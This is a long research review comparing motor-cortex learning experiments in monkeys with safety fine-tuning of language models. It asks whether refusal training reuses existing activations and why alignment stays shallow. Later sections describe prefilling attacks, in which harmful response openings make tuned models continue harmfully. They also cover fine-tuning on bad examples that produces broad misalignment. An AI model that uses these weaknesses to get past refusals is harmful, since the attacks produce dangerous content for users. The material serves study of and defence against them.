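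Suppose the familiar rule uses only the first of two factors and the new rule uses only the second. Before learning, a monkey reaches a target with the pattern $(5, 0)$, which gives a speed of 5 under the familiar rule and 0 under the new one. If it later reaches the same target with $(5, 3)$, the familiar rule still gives 5, but the new rule would give 3. Someone watching only the cursor would see no change. Losey and colleagues call this kind of improvement under the unused rule a memory trace.

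They measured the trace separately for each of the eight targets in every session, which gave 344 cases. It was positive in 218 of them and on average. Monkeys J and N showed it clearly, but the researchers couldn't distinguish the average for L, which had learned less, from zero. Where the trace was positive, it lay mostly in directions of activity that don't move the cursor under the familiar rule. It was no weaker for targets where the monkey had fully regained its old speed, so it didn't make the monkey worse at the familiar task.

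The monkeys also recovered the old behaviour by finding a new way to produce it, not by retracing the route their neural activity had taken during learning. Braun and colleagues had shown that a linear network can change its hidden activity without changing its output, and motor cortex did something similar here. A return to earlier behaviour is therefore weak evidence that learning has been undone.

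Losey and colleagues suggest that a trace could give the animal a head start if the new rule came back, but they didn't test this. In simulated networks, ordinary training produces such traces without any special mechanism for storing memories, and networks with larger traces do better when the new rule returns. Adding an input that identifies the current rule shrinks the trace but doesn't remove the head start. So a trace indicates that some learning has survived, but its absence doesn't show that the learning was lost.

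### Patterns and sequences

The manifold describes which patterns occur, but not their order. A network that can produce each pattern in a set may still be unable to produce them in a different order, because its activity at one moment largely determines what comes next.

Consider a network with two factors whose activity follows

$$x_{t+1} = Mx_t + \text{input}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

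Without input, activity that starts at $(1,0)$ moves to $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,-1)$, and back to the start. The reverse cycle uses the same four patterns equally often, so both cycles would give the same estimate of the manifold. But to go backwards from $(1,0)$, the network must reach $(0,-1)$ when its own connections would take it to $(0,1)$. The input must supply $(0,-2)$, which is twice the size of the activity, and every other step needs a push of the same size. If inputs can only push along the first factor, the reverse cycle is impossible.

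In 2025 Oby and colleagues challenged monkeys to produce their natural sequences of motor cortex activity in reverse. The monkeys couldn't do it within a session, even though reversing a sequence uses only familiar patterns.

This result means that a monkey may be unable to learn a within-manifold task if the task needs everyday patterns in an unnatural order. The earlier cursor experiments mostly measured how easily monkeys could produce suitable patterns, and the cursor rules didn't dictate a particular sequence. Reassociation also allows some change in order, since a monkey that attaches old patterns to new movements will produce them in new combinations. The reversal experiment required a much larger change, because the activity had to go against its usual course throughout.

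### Why are some rules so hard to learn?

The monkey experiments recorded neural activity, which doesn't show what changed to produce it. The connections between neurons in motor cortex might have changed, or other brain areas might have sent it different signals. Researchers have used artificial networks to find out which of these changes would produce the same pattern of success and failure.

Feulner and Clopath simulated motor cortex with recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to each other. They trained the networks to move a cursor to targets, changed the cursor rule and then retrained the connections between the units. During retraining, each unit received a signal specifying exactly how its activity should change to correct the cursor's error, as in standard training of artificial networks. With this signal, the networks learned both kinds of rule equally well. The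 connections changed by about the same amount for both, though the changes for outside-manifold rules were spread over slightly more dimensions.

After within-manifold learning, the networks' manifold overlapped heavily with the old one, even though the connections generating the activity had changed. Reassociation also fit the simulated activity best, as it had the monkeys' activity. So we can't infer from a stable manifold that the connections stayed the same.

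If the perfect signal removes the difference between the two kinds of rule, the difficulty may lie in getting a good signal. A brain has to work out which neurons caused an error. Feulner and Clopath had their network estimate this by comparing its activity with the cursor's movement. Six trials gave almost as good an estimate as fifty under within-manifold rules, but the method failed under outside-manifold rules no matter how many trials it used. In the two-unit case, for example, if the speed is $u_1 - u_2$ and both units always rise and fall together, the cursor never moves, so its movement can't show which unit to change.

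Small steps might therefore help, because the cursor's movement carries some information about how to adjust if each new rule still overlaps with the current manifold. When Feulner and Clopath put three intermediate rules between the familiar one and the final one, learning improved greatly, but only if each step began from a network that had learned the previous rule with the perfect signal. When the network had to use its own estimates throughout, errors built up from step to step and the benefit disappeared. Their model gives a plausible reason why gradual training helps, but it does not fully explain how Oby's monkeys succeeded.

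Another explanation, called "re-aiming," is that the connections within motor cortex stay the same and learning changes only the commands sent to it. A monkey already knows how to aim, so if imagining a reach to the left now moves the cursor to the right, it can aim left whenever the target is on the right. These commands can vary in only a few ways. In simulations, commands with two adjustable variables are enough for good control under within-manifold rules but not under outside-manifold ones. With more variables, good control also becomes possible under many outside-manifold rules.

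Re-aiming also predicts that a monkey will move the cursor faster in some directions than in others under the same new rule, and it predicts which directions will be faster. The manifold alone does not predict these differences. In 46 sessions from three monkeys, the cursor's best speed towards a target was lower the further the target lay from the predicted direction. The correlation was $-0.41$, compared with $-0.66$ in the simulations.

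Newer simulations of networks that receive continuous visual feedback also support the explanation that learning changes the inputs. When only the input connections could change, the networks typically regained about 90 percent of their lost success rate under within-manifold rules and 40 percent under outside-manifold ones. When the recurrent connections could change instead, the networks recovered almost completely under both, and their activity reorganised more than the monkeys' did. The second result fits the monkeys poorly, since they struggled with outside-manifold rules and kept their old repertoire of activity patterns.

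In these simulations, controllability predicted learning speed best. It measures how easily inputs can push the network's activity in the directions a rule requires. Controllability and how much the effect of feedback had to change together explained about half of the variation in learning speed across rules. Geometric measures, such as the angle between the old and new rules, explained a quarter or less. Networks that received feedback through twelve channels instead of four could learn both kinds of rule, even though their activity during the original task was about equally low-dimensional. The manifold may therefore matter partly because it usually coincides with the directions in which inputs can push activity.

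Changed inputs are the stronger explanation for learning within a session, because they account for the preserved repertoire, the incomplete recovery and the uneven speeds. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Feulner and Clopath reproduced the difference between the two kinds of rule by changing the recurrent connections in a network that had a realistic error signal. Several days of practice may well involve both processes. The cursor experiments didn't measure the connections, so they don't show how much each process contributed.

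### Limits of the experiments

The evidence comes from very few animals. Sadtler and colleagues used two monkeys, and the later analyses of repertoires and memory traces used the same two plus monkey N, with many of the same recordings. The later papers therefore add less independent support than the same number of separate experiments would. The small p-values come from many sessions with the same monkeys, so they show that the effects are reliable in those animals but are weaker evidence of how much other animals would vary. Monkey L often showed weaker effects than monkey J, which is some reason for caution.

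All of these recordings came from the arm region of primary motor cortex, and each covered about 90 units, a tiny fraction of the neurons there. Other regions may have different limits. The estimated number of dimensions also depends on the method and the task. Sadtler and colleagues found about ten on average, but their estimates ranged from 4 to 16 across days and rose with more data. A monkey doing more varied tasks would probably show a larger manifold.

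Their estimate was also flat, since it allowed any mixture of the ten patterns, whereas real activity may lie on a curved surface. If activity always stays on a circle, for example, the plane containing that circle also includes its centre, which the activity never reaches. A rule that required activity at the centre would count as within-manifold but might be impossible to learn. This could be one reason some within-manifold rules were harder than others, and why the monkeys kept to a repertoire smaller than the manifold.

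Iwama, Zhang and Ushiba (2022) report in *De Novo Brain-Computer Interfacing Deforms Manifold of Populational Neural Activity Patterns* that the manifold deformed as human volunteers learned to use a brain–computer interface. They recorded electrical activity from the volunteers' scalps and analysed it with a technique that allows for curved surfaces. Scalp recordings pick up the combined rhythms of large areas of the brain, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the monkey results. But whether a manifold appears to stay fixed during learning may depend on how researchers record the activity and what shapes their analysis allows.

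## How far the comparison with brains carries over

The monkey experiments suggest an argument about safety fine-tuning:

1. A pretrained model's activations occupy a low-dimensional region of the space available to them.
2. Brief training finds solutions inside such a region more easily than solutions outside it.
3. Safety fine-tuning is brief.
4. So safety fine-tuning mostly reuses activity that the model already produces.

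The conclusion may well be true, but this argument supports it only modestly. The claim about brief training is the weakest step, because the most likely explanations of the monkeys' difficulty mostly don't apply to a method that can adjust every weight in a network.

### Is a language model's activity low-dimensional?

By the usual measure, a model's activity can also be low-dimensional. *SPACE* (2026) describes a way to make a model that handles images and text forget chosen concepts. In that model, 49 of 4,096 directions, or about 1 percent, accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the features the researchers wanted to keep. The monkeys' manifold had about ten dimensions out of 90, or about 11 percent.

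Such counts depend on the 95 percent cut-off. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a measure without one. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th direction, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions have equal shares and 1.38 when the split is 90–10. The researchers ran 15,000 passages of web text through checkpoints of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models and measured the activations at the last token. The effective rank collapsed early in pretraining, then grew two- to threefold and later shrank, so the size of the region depends on how far pretraining has gone.

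A language model may rely on directions in which its activity varies little. When the researchers kept only the ten directions with the most variance, Pythia-1B's accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 83.8 to 22.5 percent, and OLMo-2-7B's fell from 97.0 to 15.5 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. Ten directions may be too few, but removing the highest-variance directions and keeping the rest did little harm, so variance is a poor guide to which directions these models use. In the cursor experiments, by contrast, the familiar rule used only the ten main factors, so the high-variance directions mattered by design.

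A flat region may also be the wrong shape, because some structure in language models is curved. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. The curve was a closed loop with the days in order.

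The researchers then replaced the model's activation with points along a path from one day to another and recorded its output probabilities. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. A straight path cut across the middle of the loop, and the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Across four tasks (weekdays, months, letters and ages), the curved paths kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural ones. The researchers also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths resembled the curve more than the straight line, though the match was looser for ages.

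An activation can therefore lie in the same plane as the loop and still be unlike anything the model normally produces. In these steering experiments on narrow tasks, leaving the curve gave odd outputs, but that doesn't show that training avoids leaving it.

The region can also change with the prompt. In another task, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave the model the sequence of words from a long random walk across it. The activations for those words formed a curved sheet with the grid's layout, although the weights hadn't changed. A manifold estimated from web pages might therefore miss patterns that the same base model produces when it reads a harmful request in a chat format.

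### Does brief training favour familiar activity?

An early reason to think so came from Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They restricted fine-tuning to a random low-dimensional slice of the space of weights,

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the pretrained weights, $P$ is a fixed random matrix and $z$ is a short list of trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of $z$ that gets close to the performance of full fine-tuning, for example 90 percent of it. It turned out to be tiny compared with the number of weights. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) later used slices fitted to each task. A few weights in every layer then changed far more than the others, a pattern that disappeared when the slice was random.

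These results are about weights, but the argument depends on a claim about activations. If a rank-one update pushes a layer's output in a direction outside the manifold, training a single number that scales the update is enough to produce activity the model has never shown. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore compatible with learning either within the manifold or outside it.

Gradient descent itself gives a better reason. Suppose a readout has to learn a weight for each of several uncorrelated directions of activity, and direction $i$ has variance $\lambda_i$. With a squared-error loss and a small learning rate $\eta$, the error in that weight after $t$ steps shrinks in proportion to

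$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}.$$

A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to learn. Li, Agrawal and colleagues derive a related bias in a simple linear model of language-model training, where stronger directions grow proportionally faster. *Fluctuation-learning relationship in neural networks* (2024) links learning speed to a network's spontaneous fluctuations under a different, more brain-like learning rule. Developers usually train language models with optimisers that rescale the step for each weight, which may weaken the bias.

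There is some evidence from real training that early learning depends mostly on the principal directions of a model's activations. *PRAC* (2026) saves memory by compressing the activations stored during training. In its pretraining experiments on LLaMA-style models, keeping only the principal directions slowed learning in the later stages, while keeping only random directions hindered it at the start. These models started from random weights, so the results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

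Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, show that the shape of a model's activity affects how fast it learns. Their "manifold prior" is an extra term in the training loss that pulls the activation for each item towards its own place on a chosen shape. For numbers, the shape is a generalised helix, which records a number's size along its axis and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100 as positions on circles. They fine-tuned an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, which was still learning to add, on 7,000 sums. With the prior, the model correctly answered half of a set of new sums after 900 steps and 90 percent after 1,400. Without it, the model took 4,150 steps to reach half and about five times as long to reach 90 percent. When the numbers were shuffled on the helix, the model didn't reach half within ten passes through the data.

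So the right geometry helps a lot, but only under certain conditions. The helix made multiplication worse, and it lowered accuracy on addition once the model could already add well. Hong and colleagues conclude that a prior speeds up a computation the model is already forming but doesn't create a new one. They also changed the geometry to suit the task, whereas in the monkey experiments the geometry stayed fixed and limited what the animal could learn. If one extra loss term can reorganise a model's number representations during a short fine-tuning run, the existing geometry may not limit what the model can learn very much.

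The biggest doubt about the comparison comes from simulations of motor cortex, in which networks given a perfect error signal learned within-manifold and outside-manifold cursor rules equally well. Outside-manifold learning fell behind when Feulner and Clopath added noise to the signal, sent it to only some of the units, or let only some of the connections change. Even when only 20 percent of the connections could change, the networks still learned fairly well as long as every unit received the signal.

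Supervised fine-tuning is close to the perfect-signal case because backpropagation computes exactly how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on the current batch. On this evidence, full supervised fine-tuning should readily produce activity outside the manifold. Reinforcement learning has a noisier signal, since one score covers a whole response, and LoRA limits the changes that training can make. Either the noise or the limits could again bias training somewhat toward familiar activity. That would fit the finding of Li, Zheng and colleagues that small transformers kept more of their original sensitivities under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, but the KL penalty in those runs explains the finding just as well.

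### How brief is safety fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is brief compared with pretraining. Li, Agrawal and colleagues studied OLMo-2 models trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They also followed a reinforcement learning run in another model family, which lasted 2,400 steps and taught mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. Safety training is usually a small share of the training after pretraining, as it was for Olmo 3.

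The argument holds only if safety training is brief in the way that an hour or two of practice was brief for the monkeys, and there is no way to convert training steps into hours of practice. One step may use a few examples or thousands, and how far it moves the weights depends on the learning rate. Nobody knows whether 2,400 steps is more like one session with the cursor or several days of practice.

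The addition experiment suggests that a fairly short fine-tuning run can teach a model a good deal. Even without the prior, fine-tuning on 7,000 sums eventually brought the early OLMo-2 checkpoint to about 95 percent accuracy on new ones. The model had already begun to learn addition, so fine-tuning did not create the ability from scratch. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a run must have reused existing activity just because it was short compared with pretraining.

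### Signs of reuse after fine-tuning

Separate evidence comes from observing what fine-tuned models do. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied roughly the reverse of safety training. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Nadaf started with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Nadaf ran the model on identical responses twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. In each of four subject areas, the differences in activation gave a set of four directions out of 5,120, and these sets overlapped heavily. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing these directions from its activations at every pass. The share of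 broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time.

This is good evidence, though from only one model, that one short fine-tuning run depended on existing directions. But that model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had already been through assistant training, which may have created those directions. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so the intervention may have blocked learning more generally.

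Broader comparisons are harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with four versions fine-tuned on different tasks. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models' activations stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but breaking the activations down into interpretable features showed that fine-tuning repeatedly disrupted features unrelated to the task.

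Li, Agrawal and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of later training. Its effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning. The rise doesn't establish that activity spread into new directions, because effective rank also goes up when activity evens out across existing ones. A change from a 90–10 split to a 50–50 one raises it from 1.38 to 2 without adding a direction. The fall fits reuse better. After reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than it had before that stage when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. We would expect this if training had concentrated the model on some of the solutions it could already produce. The researchers describe their findings as mostly correlational.

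### Where monkeys and models differ

Sadtler and colleagues changed the readout and kept the goal the same. Safety fine-tuning can leave the final step that turns activations into token probabilities almost unchanged, but it changes the goal, because the model has to respond differently to some requests. A closer experiment would keep the familiar cursor rule and reward the monkey for moving the cursor left whenever a red target appeared on the right. The monkey can already move the cursor left, so it would need to learn when to do so.

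Similarly, a base model can already write a refusal, because its training text contains many. This is a more direct reason than the monkey results to expect that safety training reuses existing activity to produce the refusal itself. It doesn't show whether the model must build a new detector for harmful requests.

Fine-tuning can also change more of a network than probably changes in a monkey's brain in an hour. In *Feedback control of recurrent circuits imposes dynamical constraints on learning*, Gurnani et al. compared simulated networks with the monkey recordings by measuring how much of the variance stayed in the original manifold after within-manifold learning. At the same percentile, the figure was 90 percent for the monkeys, 94 percent for networks that changed only their inputs, and 78 percent for networks that changed their internal connections. Ordinary fine-tuning is more like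 the last group, which matched the monkeys worst. Writing a better prompt is the closest equivalent to changing only the inputs, since it leaves every weight unchanged.

Activity also unfolds differently in a transformer than in motor cortex. In motor cortex, largely the same connections carry activity from one moment to the next, so learning that changes one transition may disturb others. A transformer has separate weights for each layer, so training can change what one layer does without changing the next layer's weights. For each new token, all the layers run again with the same weights, and each chosen token becomes part of the input. If training changes the first word of a response from "Sure" to "I", the rest of the response may change too, even if the model would still continue from "Sure" exactly as before.

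### A direct test

Researchers could run the cursor experiment on a language model. Let $h$ be the model's final activation vector and $U$ the matrix that turns it into a score for each token. Using ordinary text, find the $k$ directions that hold most of the variance in $h$ and put them in the columns of a matrix $V$. Then replace the readout $U$ with $UR$, where $R$ is a rotation. For a change inside the main subspace, use

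$$R_{\text{in}} = VQV^{\top} + (I - VV^{\top}),$$

where $Q$ rotates the $k$ main directions among themselves and everything else stays put. For a change outside it, turn each main direction part of the way towards a direction the model hardly uses. Freeze the new readout, train the other weights on ordinary text, and count the steps until the model regains most of its lost performance.

*Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* also defines inside-manifold changes for simulated neurons as rotations that preserve the subspace. Rotations keep the size of the readout weights fixed, which matters because *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) shows that larger readout weights can lead a network to a different kind of solution. Rotations also keep the original outputs possible in both conditions, because if the network learns to produce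 $R^{\top}h$ in place of $h$, the new readout gives $URR^{\top}h = Uh$. A difference in learning speed between the conditions would then reflect how hard the solution is to find.

As in the monkey study, the two kinds of change must also match in how much they hurt performance at first and how far they rotate the readout. Researchers could try many rotations and keep pairs that match on both measures. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* shows why the initial harm must match. Its simulated network made larger errors after an outside-manifold change, but the inside-manifold change had not disrupted performance at first. Each condition should also run at its own best learning rate, so that the result doesn't depend on a rate that suits only one of them.

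If the model recovers much faster from inside changes, that supports the claim about brief training. If the speeds match under full supervised training but differ with LoRA or a noisy reward, that would favour the explanation from simulated motor cortex, and the argument would apply to only some kinds of safety training.

Nobody appears to have published this test on a language model as of December 2026. The closest study is *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which swaps readouts between checkpoints of small language models to separate progress in the readout from progress in the activations. For two tasks, agreement across relative clauses and comparison of numbers, no readout the researchers tried closed the performance gap. The study doesn't compare learning speeds inside and outside the main subspace. The evidence from recurrent networks is mixed. Unlike Feulner and Clopath, *Aligned and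 oblique dynamics* reports slower learning when the readout moves off the manifold at the same size.

The test would still involve a changed readout, which safety training doesn't need. A version closer to safety would train a base model twice to refuse harmful requests, once with every update confined to the main subspace and once with every update confined to the rest, and compare how many steps each run took to reach the same refusal rate. *SPACE* did something like the second run. It restricted updates to directions that the features to be kept hardly used, and the accuracy of a newly trained classifier at recognising the unwanted concepts still fell from over 95 percent to 71 percent. Without a matched run inside the main subspace, we can't tell whether learning there would have been faster.

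## Whether the change reaches past the first words of a response

Researchers can also look for the effect of safety training in a model's output, token by token. They give a base model and its tuned version the same prompt and partial response, then compare the probabilities each assigns to the next token. If the probabilities differ at the start of the response but are similar for nearly all later tokens, training may have done little more than change which kind of response the model starts, among those the base model could already produce.

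### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a capable assistant, LIMA, with only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The same year, Lin and colleagues compared base and chat models token by token. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), which recounts both studies, the differences lay almost entirely in linking words, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, while the words that carried an answer's content stayed the same.

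The superficial alignment hypothesis didn't specify how small a change must be to count as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the size of a change by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the pretrained model. Programs of a few kilobytes could adapt pretrained models to do well at mathematics, translation and following instructions. In tests on intermediate checkpoints, strong performance after pretraining alone often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and later training reduced that to less than a kilobyte. By this measure post-training has a large effect, though none of the tasks concerned safety.

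A short program can add new computation to a model as well as reweight existing paths. In a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, one new direction for detecting harm takes about four kilobytes at one byte per entry.

### How a refusal begins

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) applied the token-by-token comparison to safety. They call alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of a response. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to judge whether each response was harmful. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and a tuned Gemma-7B model began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

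They then started the base models' answers with refusal phrases like these and let the models write the rest. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

People who begin by declining rarely go on to comply, and the base models had evidently learned this from their pretraining text. But the researchers supplied the phrase "I cannot" only for harmful requests, so the base models didn't have to decide which requests to refuse. A tuned model has to make that decision itself, beginning with "I cannot" when asked how to build a bomb but not when asked how to bake bread.

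To test whether tuning still affects a model's predictions after a response has started badly, Qi and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused requests to generate a harmful answer to each instruction. At every token of those answers, they computed the KL divergence of the tuned model's prediction from the base model's. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. So once a tuned model has begun a harmful answer, it predicts the rest much as the base model would. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42 percent of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57 percent.

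Shallow training can still make a harmful answer very unlikely, because the probability of an answer $h$ is a product,

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

where $h_1$ is its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. If training cuts the first factor from 0.8 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.72 to 0.0009.

Part of the drop in KL divergence may be unrelated to safety. Earlier words limit what can come next, so any two models may agree more as a text goes on. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens at each position that the base model favoured more than the tuned model did. For harmful requests, the count fell from 45 in the first few positions to 35 from about the fifteenth token on. For harmless requests, it fell from 30 to 25. The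 models grew closer in both cases, and only a little faster on harmful requests. However, the base model was from Llama 3.1 and the tuned model was from Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release.

In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured which tokens changed most over whole responses to harmful questions. They averaged the difference in each token's probability between the tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The ten tokens whose probability rose most included "I", "cannot", "but" and "provide". Adding 5 to the scores of the top 50 tokens at every position cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5 percent to 0.5 percent. Doing the same to random tokens gave a rate of 35.0 percent.

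Adding 5 to a token's score multiplies its odds against an unboosted token by $e^5$, or about 148, the same factor that favoured refusals in the earlier worked example of reward training. Reweighting 50 tokens this way was enough to stop nearly all harmful answers. But Wang and colleagues tested it only on harmful prompts, and the same boost would apply equally to harmless ones. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the rate of harmful answers only to 41.5 percent, so most of the model's safe responses didn't depend on those tokens.

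### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues also tried to make the change reach further into the response. They built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer, and then an abrupt refusal. The harmful beginning was empty half the time and otherwise 1 to 100 tokens long. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and, to keep it helpful, on ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier responses.

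The new model's KL divergence from the base model rose substantially at later tokens. When a response already began with five tokens of a harmful answer, the new model continued harmfully in 2.8 percent of cases, down from 42.1 percent. With forty tokens, the rate was 4.5 percent, down from 57.0 percent. Its win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

The effect weakens as the harmful beginning gets longer. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training with harmful beginnings of 50 tokens. The model then continued harmfully in 3.8 percent of cases after 25 harmful tokens, 9.0 percent after 50 and 20.9 percent after 100. A control model trained only on ordinary refusals did so in 75 to 84 percent of cases at those lengths.

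A few hundred examples can therefore push the change well past the first words, so these models aren't limited to shallow changes. The deeper change may not need much new computation. The harmful request is still in the prompt when the model is forty tokens into its answer, so a signal that already marks the request as harmful could act at more positions. The model might instead have learned to recognise harm in its own half-written answer, which would take more new computation. The rates of harmful continuation don't show which of these happened.

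### Why the change stays near the start

The formula for reward training with a KL penalty gives one reason. Split a response into an opening $o$ and a continuation $c$. Once the model has written the opening, the optimal probability of the continuation is

$$\text{new}(c \mid x, o) = \frac{\text{base}(c \mid x, o)\; e^{r(x,o,c)/\beta}}{\sum_{c'} \text{base}(c' \mid x, o)\; e^{r(x,o,c')/\beta}}.$$

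Suppose every continuation of this opening earns the same reward, $r_o$. Then $e^{r_o/\beta}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. The base probabilities left in the denominator add up to 1, and

$$\text{new}(c \mid x, o) = \text{base}(c \mid x, o).$$

Changing the continuation would add to the KL penalty and earn nothing, so the best model leaves it alone.

However, the formula predicts a shallow change only to the extent that the opening determines the reward. In the earlier worked example, a response that began with "Sure" could still become a refusal, so the optimal model greatly changed what came after that word.

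Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, measures that extent. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of a response given its first $t$ tokens. The "harm information" of token $t$ is

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(h_t \mid y_{<t})\big],$$

the amount by which learning that token typically changes the forecast. Added up over all tokens, these amounts equal the total variance in harm. In the worked example, count compliance as a harm of 1 and refusal as 0. The base model complies 90 percent of the time, so the total variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Compliance follows "I" 60 percent of the time and "Sure" 97.5 percent, so the opening contributes $0.2 \times 0.3^2 + 0.8 \times 0.075^2 = 0.0225$. That is only a quarter of the total, and later tokens settle the rest. If the base model always refused after "I" and never after "Sure", the opening would account for everything.

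Young proves that tokens written after harm is settled contribute nothing to the training signal from the harm score. When the pressure to avoid harm is weak compared with the KL penalty, the change at each position is also at most proportional to that position's harm information. If the opening settles harm, more data or better optimisation won't extend the change to later tokens, so developers have to change the objective. Young assumes the harm score is known and exact and doesn't measure harm information in a real model, so the proofs don't show how often openings settle harm.

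The simplest version of the result also assumes that training can adjust each position separately. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a change meant for the first token can disturb later ones. Young predicts that these side effects will be unrelated to harm. If so, a higher KL divergence late in a response would be poor evidence of deep alignment, and researchers should also measure how often the model begins a harmful response and then refuses to continue.

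A changed objective could reward the model for turning back at any point in a response. Young shows that, at positions after harm is settled, this reward adds a constant to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model would turn back 1 percent of the time, adding 5 to the log-odds raises the rate to 60 percent. If it would do so once in a million times, adding 5 raises the rate only to about 0.015 percent. This kind of deep alignment therefore still depends on behaviour that the base model already shows occasionally.

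Training can also fail to change behavior past the first words of a response because it includes few or no examples in which a harmful answer has already begun. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example responses don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own responses, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it has few harmful openings to learn from. If it began a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, 31,000 harmful prompts, as many prompts as Ouyang and colleagues used in total, would yield about three examples.

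#### Predictable refusals

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't score whole responses, so it needs a different explanation. Lyu and colleagues base theirs on a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, which they call autoregressive consistency. Their theorem assumes that, far enough into any refusal or harmful answer in the training data, the base model's probability for the next token is arbitrarily close to 1. That leaves little to learn about these later tokens. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's logit is one minus its probability, so it is 0.98 for a token at 0.02 and 0.01 for a token at 0.99. They show that late predictions therefore stay close to the base model's under both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

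Real models fit the theorem's assumption only loosely. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. The theorem bounds the gradient of late predictions by $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. This bound is $0.14C$ for $\epsilon = 0.01$ but rises to $C$ for $\epsilon = 0.5$, which holds at every position anyway and so can't explain a difference between early and late ones. The theorem also requires a learning rate low enough to limit how far the weights move throughout training, which itself helps to keep late predictions from changing.

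The basic idea can hold under a weaker assumption. Lyu and colleagues note that a probability of 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are equally good. If the base model spreads its probability over those wordings in the same proportions as the training data, the updates from different examples cancel on average, even though each one is large. Training on late tokens would then change the model little, even if the model were not nearly certain of them. Qi and colleagues' results make this plausible for refusals, since a base model given the opening of a refusal already continues it well.

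#### Weak signals at later tokens

Bach and colleagues attribute shallowness to the structure of training. They argue, without proving it, that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their gradients, and that early tokens receive gradients from many later predictions as well as their own. Even if this is right, more signal at early positions need not produce a change only at those positions, because the gradients update weights that the model uses at every position.

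Their measurements suggest that the end of a response changes too. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence on harmful requests started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. Even 0.5 is a considerable difference, roughly equivalent to moving from a 50–50 choice to 95–5.

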